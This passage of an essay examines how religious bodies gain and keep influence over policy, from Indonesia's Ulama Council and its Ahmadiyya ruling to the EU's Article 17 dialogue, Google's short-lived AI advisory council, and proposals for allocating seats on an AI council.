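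Outsiders do not know how much the council earned. New Mandala's *Politics of Halal certification* reports that the council takes government money but calls itself a non-governmental organisation and does not publish its accounts. In the article, a coordinator at Indonesia Corruption Watch explains that officials who investigate the scholars can expect people to accuse the government of persecuting the scholars. The council's recognition thus protected its income from scrutiny.

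In 2014 parliament transferred certification to a state agency, which took over in 2019. The council had strongly objected to a similar draft in 2008, but when the minister launched the agency, the council's deputy chairman welcomed it and said the council had been behind the drafting of the law (The Jakarta Post's *Government ends MUI's authority to issue halal certificates* (2017)). He had good reason to welcome it, because under the law the agency could not certify a product until the council's scholars had approved it at a fatwa hearing. This made the council's fatwa a compulsory step in certifying most of the food, drink and skin products Indonesians use.

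The council's testing institute still resented the loss, and in 2019 its regional branches asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the law. They argued that the public had accepted the institute since 1989 (Indonesia's Constitutional Court, *Halal Certification Changed Hands, LPPOM MUI Challenges Halal Guarantee Law*, 2019). The court dismissed the case. Later rules allowed universities, state bodies and other Islamic organisations to inspect products. They also created a separate fatwa committee, which decides cases for the smallest businesses and those where the council misses a deadline (Indonesia's Constitutional Court, *Experts*, 2024).

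In October 2026 the Indonesian government put off compulsory halal certification for many products by two years. *Government extends some halal certification deadlines to 2028* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that the government acted on the advice of various associations. The Ulama Council opposed the delay, according to CNN Indonesia's *MUI Tak Setuju Wajib Halal Ditunda, Ini Alasannya* (2026).

A state can take back a monopoly it has allowed a religious body to build, but in this case that took three decades and several laws, and the council still does not publish its accounts. A similar monopoly could form in AI if a government required a national council's approval for any chatbot that answers religious questions. The council could charge every developer a fee, and developers would have little reason to pay a rival council for a second opinion.

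### The ruling against the Ahmadiyya

The Ahmadiyya movement was founded in British India in the nineteenth century. Its members consider themselves Muslims, but most regard their founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, as a prophet, which other Muslims generally consider heresy. Ahmadis had lived fairly peacefully in Indonesia since the 1920s or 1930s. In 1980 the Ulama Council declared the movement dangerous, but the government did nothing. Crisis Group describes a different outcome a generation later.

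1. In January 2005 officials from the police, the army, the intelligence agency and several ministries met to discuss the movement. Two men from the council attended, one of them a long-time campaigner for a ban. He joined the small team that drafted a recommendation to the president, which called for a ban.
2. In July 2005 President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono opened the council's congress and offered it "a central role in matters regarding the Islamic faith". The congress declared the Ahmadiyya outside Islam and said the government was obliged to stop them spreading their teachings.
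3. In November 2007 the president told the council that once it had issued a fatwa, "the tools of the state can do their duty". The council asked for a bigger budget to monitor deviant beliefs.
4. On 9 June 2008 two ministers and the attorney general ordered Ahmadis who call themselves Muslims to stop spreading their belief in a later prophet, or face legal sanctions.

Ma'ruf Amin, the scholar who signed the 2005 ruling and later became Indonesia's vice-president, was on the president's advisory council by 2008 and argued there for a complete ban. A constitutional lawyer on the council replied that any restriction would violate freedom of religion, and four other members agreed. The decree was a compromise, and almost nobody was satisfied with it.

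The council was only one cause of the decree. Hardline groups had lobbied the ministries for years, elections were approaching, and the government feared more violence after a militia attacked a rally for religious freedom on 1 June. The same council's 1980 ruling had led to nothing. The main differences in 2005 were that there were organised campaigners outside the council and that the president had promised to listen to it.

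Ma'ruf Amin later denied that the council had ever told anyone to discriminate against Ahmadis, but people who attacked them usually quoted its fatwa, according to *The Council of Indonesian Ulama (Majelis Ulama Indonesia, MUI) and Religious Freedom* (2011). *Ahmadiyah and the Freedom of Religion* concludes that the ruling led to more attacks. In the weeks after the decree, crowds sealed off Ahmadi mosques in West Java, in one case while police watched, and the council began organising its own teams to check whether Ahmadis were obeying.

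Officials met Ahmadi leaders seven times from September 2007 and received a twelve-point statement of the movement's beliefs. But in these meetings the officials were examining the Ahmadis, whose accusers helped write the recommendations.

An AI company could repeat this without meaning harm. If it asked the council how a chatbot should describe Ahmadis, the council would presumably say they are not Muslims, and the chatbot could then tell that to everyone in Indonesia who asked, including Ahmadi children.

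The council's politics have also changed several times. New Mandala reports that Islamist activists won places on its board in 2015, and that in 2020 the council replaced them with more pluralist scholars, mainly from the country's two largest Muslim organisations. A government that gives a permanent seat to a council whose leaders it trusts is also giving that seat to their successors.

### Article 17 and the humanists' complaint

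The European Union recognises churches in Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which has been in force since December 2009 and requires an "open, transparent and regular" dialogue with churches and non-religious organisations. The article gives them a formal voice but no vote, and all member states would have to agree to change it. The idea goes back to a 1994 initiative by Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which sought a spiritual and ethical dimension for European integration (European Parliament's *Article 17 TFEU*).

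In March 2011 the European Humanist Federation, which represented about 50 organisations, proposed a seminar under this article on the exemptions that let religious employers treat job applicants differently because of their beliefs. The Commission asked it to choose another subject, such as energy, migration or the economy. In October the humanists complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. While he was looking into the case, the Commission held a full-day seminar with the churches on freedom of religion. The humanists said the Commission had offered them only a 90-minute meeting with junior officials.

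The Ombudsman, Nikiforos Diamandouros, decided the case in January 2013. The Commission had rejected the proposal, arguing that the seminar would go beyond the spirit of Article 17 because the treaty protects the status of churches under national law. Diamandouros found that rejecting it for this reason was maladministration, since discussing a law cannot change anyone's status. But he left the choice of priority topics to the Commission, and he thought that two proposals were too few to prove discrimination.

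The humanists had also pointed out that 19 of the Commission's 26 meetings were with churches. Diamandouros was not convinced that this was manifestly disproportionate and thought an exact balance would be impossible. He was probably right about the number, since Pew Research Center estimated that about a quarter of Europeans had no religion in 2020, and the other seven meetings were slightly more than a quarter of the total. The humanists' stronger complaint was about who chose the subjects, because a group that may speak only on energy and migration cannot challenge the legal privileges of the other groups.

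The topic still reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2018 on the case of Vera Egenberger, a woman with no religion who had applied for a job with a German Protestant charity. The judges held that national courts must be able to check whether a church employer really needs someone of its own faith, and that Article 17 does not exempt churches from this check. Germany's constitutional court ruled in favour of the charity in 2025, but the argument had taken place in public, where the churches did not control the agenda.

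### AI in the Brussels dialogue

The Commission first devoted one of its annual meetings with non-religious organisations to AI in 2018. Of the twelve guests listed in EU Reporter's *Commission discusses ethical and social impact with philosophical and non-confessional organizations*, four represented Masonic bodies and most of the others led humanist or secularist associations. Very few non-religious Europeans belong to such groups, so these guests could speak for them no better than bishops can speak for ordinary believers.

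By June 2026 both the religious and humanist sides of the dialogue had a place in the discussion of AI. At the Commission's seminar on 8 June, Dorothea Winter, an ethicist nominated by Humanists International, asked for a right to human review of important automated decisions. She also wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI that changes their working conditions, and a public trust to run publicly funded computing (Humanists International, *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control*, 2026). Thomas Ploug, a Danish Lutheran, spoke for the Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches in the Conference of European Churches (*CEC contributes to EU dialogue on ethical and social impact*, 2026). He too wanted rights that individuals could use to protect themselves from AI systems.

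Florin Pop, who represented the Orthodox churches, told a Romanian broadcaster that people can fully embrace human dignity and freedom only through the sacramental life of the Church (Basilica.ro's *Church leaders, EU officials discuss Artificial Intelligence's impact on human dignity* (2026)). A regulator could not act on Pop's statement, though it could act on what Winter and Ploug asked for.

Ploug directs a university centre for AI ethics, and Pop runs a doctoral school in computer science. The Catholic bishops sent a theologian to the Parliament's session the next day, according to COMECE's *Artificial Intelligence must serve the human person* (2026). In October the bishops issued a separate declaration on AI, addressed to the EU and its member states (ICN's *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence*). Churches with an office in Brussels can therefore use the treaty dialogue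 and also lobby as other groups do.

Access to the planning seems less equal. On 25 February the Parliament's vice-president for the dialogue, Antonella Sberna, held a restricted meeting about topics for 2026 and 2027. *The Chaplain-President in the European Parliament*, a notice from an Anglican chaplaincy in Belgium, lists the lobbyists present: Catholic, Anglican, Protestant, Evangelical, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, Baha'i and Mormon. It mentions no humanists. They may have had their own meeting, as the Commission has often met religious and humanist groups separately. Publishing the attendance and minutes of both meetings would show whether access was equal. The Ombudsman asked the Commission in 2013 to clarify its rules.

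### Google's nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. The council planned to meet four times that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender people, immigration and climate change. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

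The council had no power, so the dispute was about the recognition that came with a seat. The petitioners thought that a seat would make James's views look respectable and that transgender people would be harmed as a result. James replied in The Washington Post that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility. Google had published no criteria for choosing members, so it had no principled answer to either side.

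None of the eight was a religious leader. But many bishops, imams and Orthodox rabbis hold views on sex and gender close to those the petition condemned, and a similar council could easily fail if it included one of them. A company that wants to avoid this will probably invite clergy its staff already like. That would strengthen the liberal wing of each faith, while the conservative wing would hear about the consultation afterwards and distrust its results.

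### Who speaks for religion at the UN

In July 2026 all members of the UN held their first dedicated meeting on AI governance, in Geneva (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). The Catholic Church has better access to such talks than any other religion because the Holy See is an observer state. In June the Holy See's UN mission commented on the new scientific panel whose findings feed into the Geneva meeting, and called for "a rigorous assessment" of AI's risks and opportunities (Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for 'rigorous assessment' of AI*). The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation also has observer status, but it speaks for governments. The World Council of Churches and the Baha'i International Community take part in UN affairs as non-governmental organisations, alongside thousands of others.

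One person can also hold several seats. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who wrote the Rome Call's addendum on generative AI, sat on the 39-member AI advisory body that the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2023. In January 2024 the Italian government put him in charge of its commission on AI and the news media. Both presumably chose him because he knows the subject well, but the second appointment did not add a new religious voice.

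At the AI for Good summit, held in Geneva the same week as the UN dialogue, the Muslim Council of Elders, a body of Muslim scholars, organised a session with Globethics, a Swiss-based ethics foundation. Al Bayan's *مجلس حكماء المسلمين يجمع قادة الأديان ورواد التكنولوجيا في جنيف* (2026), which carries an Emirati state news agency report, describes it as the summit's first event to bring religious leaders and the technology industry together. The speakers it quotes include the Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green, as the Vatican's delegate, and Chinmay Pandya, a Hindu university leader, but no Muslim scholars.

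Religious groups have produced most of the national material on their own initiative, and it covers only some faiths. In October five Swiss Christian bodies adopted ten guidelines on AI (Kenny 2026, *Swiss churches and Christian organisations adopt 10 guidelines*). A bishop involved said that progress is good only if it serves everyone, but no Muslim, Jewish or secular organisation helped to draft the text. In the United States, AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* offers two five-unit courses, one for Christians and one for Muslims, to prepare congregations for policy debates. The project tested them with churches, mosques and a Muslim college on the west coast. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, funded the project. Other faiths may get courses later, but so far the institute has helped only two religions prepare for debates in which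 it has a position of its own.

### Governments behind the interfaith bodies

The Muslim Council of Elders, based in Abu Dhabi, was founded in 2014. That November the United Arab Emirates listed the International Union of Muslim Scholars as a terrorist organisation. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, the scholar who had defended the polio vaccine in the Kano dispute, led that union from Qatar. The quarrel was mainly about the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement that Qatar had supported and the Emirates opposed. Anyone who asks the Abu Dhabi council to speak for Sunni scholars is therefore taking a side in that quarrel, perhaps without knowing it.

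The Emirates also sponsor the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which helped organise the signing of the Rome Call in Hiroshima. The other organisers were the Pontifical Academy for Life, Religions for Peace Japan and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, the Holy See Press Office reports. The Rabbinate is an Israeli state institution and the Academy belongs to the Holy See, so three of the four hosts had ties to a government. The Emirates also have a direct stake in the industry, since MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, bought into OpenAI in 2024. This does not mean that Abu Dhabi told the clerics what to say, but a body that depends on Abu Dhabi is badly placed to ask for limits on companies Abu Dhabi partly owns.

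A religiously mixed board does not solve this problem. Saudi Arabia, Austria and Spain founded an interfaith centre in Vienna in 2012, with the Holy See as an observer and Christians, Muslims, Jews, Buddhists and Hindus among its directors. Saudi Arabia provided most of the money. Critics thought the centre helped Saudi Arabia's reputation while saying little about its executions, and in 2019 Austria's parliament voted for Austria to withdraw. The centre later moved to Lisbon.

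An invitation can strengthen the company that accepts it as much as the religious body that sends it. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of it, and Anthropic sued. A week before the pope presented his encyclical with Christopher Olah of Anthropic, Winfield (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encylical*, wrote that Olah's presence suggested AI would become a new source of friction between the pope and the administration. Leo gained a speaker who understood frontier models, while Anthropic appeared beside a widely admired moral leader in the middle of its lawsuit. OpenAI and Google had no speaker at the event.

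### Dividing twelve seats

Suppose the UN created an AI council with twelve seats for the world's religions and for people with none. Pew Research Center's count for 2020, published in June 2025, gives each group's share of the world's population. The simplest way to share out the seats has three steps.

1. Multiply each share by twelve. Christians are entitled to 3.46 seats, Muslims to 3.07, people with no religion to 2.90, Hindus to 1.79, Buddhists to 0.49, all other religions together to 0.26 and Jews to 0.02.
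2. Give each group the whole number in its result. This fills nine seats.
3. Give the remaining three to the largest fractions. These belong to people with no religion, Hindus and Buddhists, who beat the Christians by 0.49 to 0.46.

Many European parliaments use another rule, the D'Hondt method. It divides each group's share by one, two, three and so on, and gives the seats to the twelve highest results. The Christians' fourth result, 28.8 ÷ 4 = 7.2, is well above the Buddhists' first, 4.1, and the Buddhists get no seats. The table compares both outcomes with the traditions that organisers or news reports named at two AI events.

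| Group | Share of world | Seats, largest fractions | Seats, D'Hondt | Hiroshima, July 2024 | New York, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 3 | 4 | Yes | Greek Orthodox, Mormon |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 3 | 3 | Yes | None named |
| No religion | 24.2% | 3 | 3 | None named | None named |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 1 | 0 | Yes | None named |
| Other religions | 2.2% | 0 | 0 | Zoroastrian, Baha'i | Sikh, Baha'i |
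| Jews | 0.2% | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The lists of participants are incomplete, so a Muslim or Buddhist delegate may well have attended in New York. But people with no religion do not appear at either event, though they would hold about a quarter of the seats if seats were allocated by share of world population. Pew now estimates that about 76 per cent of the world's population is religious. The Vatican cited 85 per cent after the Hiroshima event, and Pew's figure is lower mainly because it changed how it counts religion in China.

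The three non-religious seats would be hard to fill fairly. About two-thirds of the world's people without a religion live in China, where humanist associations of the European kind hardly exist and the state would expect to choose the delegates. The three Muslim seats would also be hard to fill fairly, because Shia Muslims make up between a tenth and an eighth of all Muslims and a proportional rule would give every seat to Sunnis. A Sunni council would then rule on matters such as donor eggs, on which Shia jurists differ.

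Small religions are far better represented at real events than in the table. If seats were allocated by population, a council would need roughly 250 members before Jews got one. Yet Jewish law covers responsibility for dangerous property in detail, and its usefulness doesn't depend on how many Jews there are. Small minorities also have more to fear from a system that someone else has trained to describe them. These are good reasons to hear from them, but whoever decides which small groups qualify has considerable power. Sikhs attended in New York, but nobody reported a Jain or a follower of a traditional African religion there.

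### Boards that stayed open

Indonesia has tried a compromise that guarantees every religion one seat and divides the rest by population. A 2006 regulation set up Forums for Religious Harmony on this basis, with at least 17 members in each district. Anyone who wants to build a place of worship needs the forum's written approval, the signed support of 60 neighbours and the identity cards of 90 future users. In a district that is almost entirely Muslim, the five smaller recognised religions would have about five seats and Muslims about twelve. Crisis Group expected minorities to struggle for approval, whether they were Christians in West Java or Muslims in West Papua. Having seats did not protect them, because the forum could still block a building that only they needed.

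German public television has had more success. The council that supervises the broadcaster ZDF has 60 members from all parts of society. The Protestant and Catholic churches have two seats each, and the Central Council of Jews has one. In 2014 the constitutional court ruled that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats. It also told legislators to keep the membership up to date as society changes. The states then added seats for Muslims and for gay and transgender people, among others.

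No church has come close to controlling ZDF, because all the religious members together hold six of the 60 seats. The example is imperfect because nearly half of Germans belong to no religion, and the law gives them no seat as such. But a court that could overrule the politicians had asked whether the old members were keeping new ones out, and no court can ask that of Google or the Vatican.

Under a 1972 American law, a federal advisory committee lapses after two years unless the government renews it, and its members must represent a fair balance of views. The balance requirement is fairly weak, as the changes to President Bush's bioethics council showed. The expiry date is more useful because officials must regularly justify keeping a committee, whereas otherwise its critics would have to campaign to abolish it. The law does not apply to a company's own advisers.

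Citizens' assemblies avoid entrenchment more completely than any council. Ireland's assembly disbanded when it finished its work, so neither the bishops nor the atheists who had addressed it had a seat to defend. The dialogue in Brussels works partly the same way, since each organisation nominates a different speaker for each event. After 17 years, no religious body has gained a monopoly there like the Ulama Council's. The speakers also collect no fees and have no power to approve or refuse anything.

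When they appoint their steering group, the organisers of the Faith-AI Covenant could publish how they choose members, replace a third of them each year, and keep some seats for groups that have never had one. These rules would still favour organisations with staff who can fill in an application and fly to Singapore. A Sikh charity with a paid policy officer can do that more easily than a village temple, so the organisers would also have to pay for travel and say where that money comes from.
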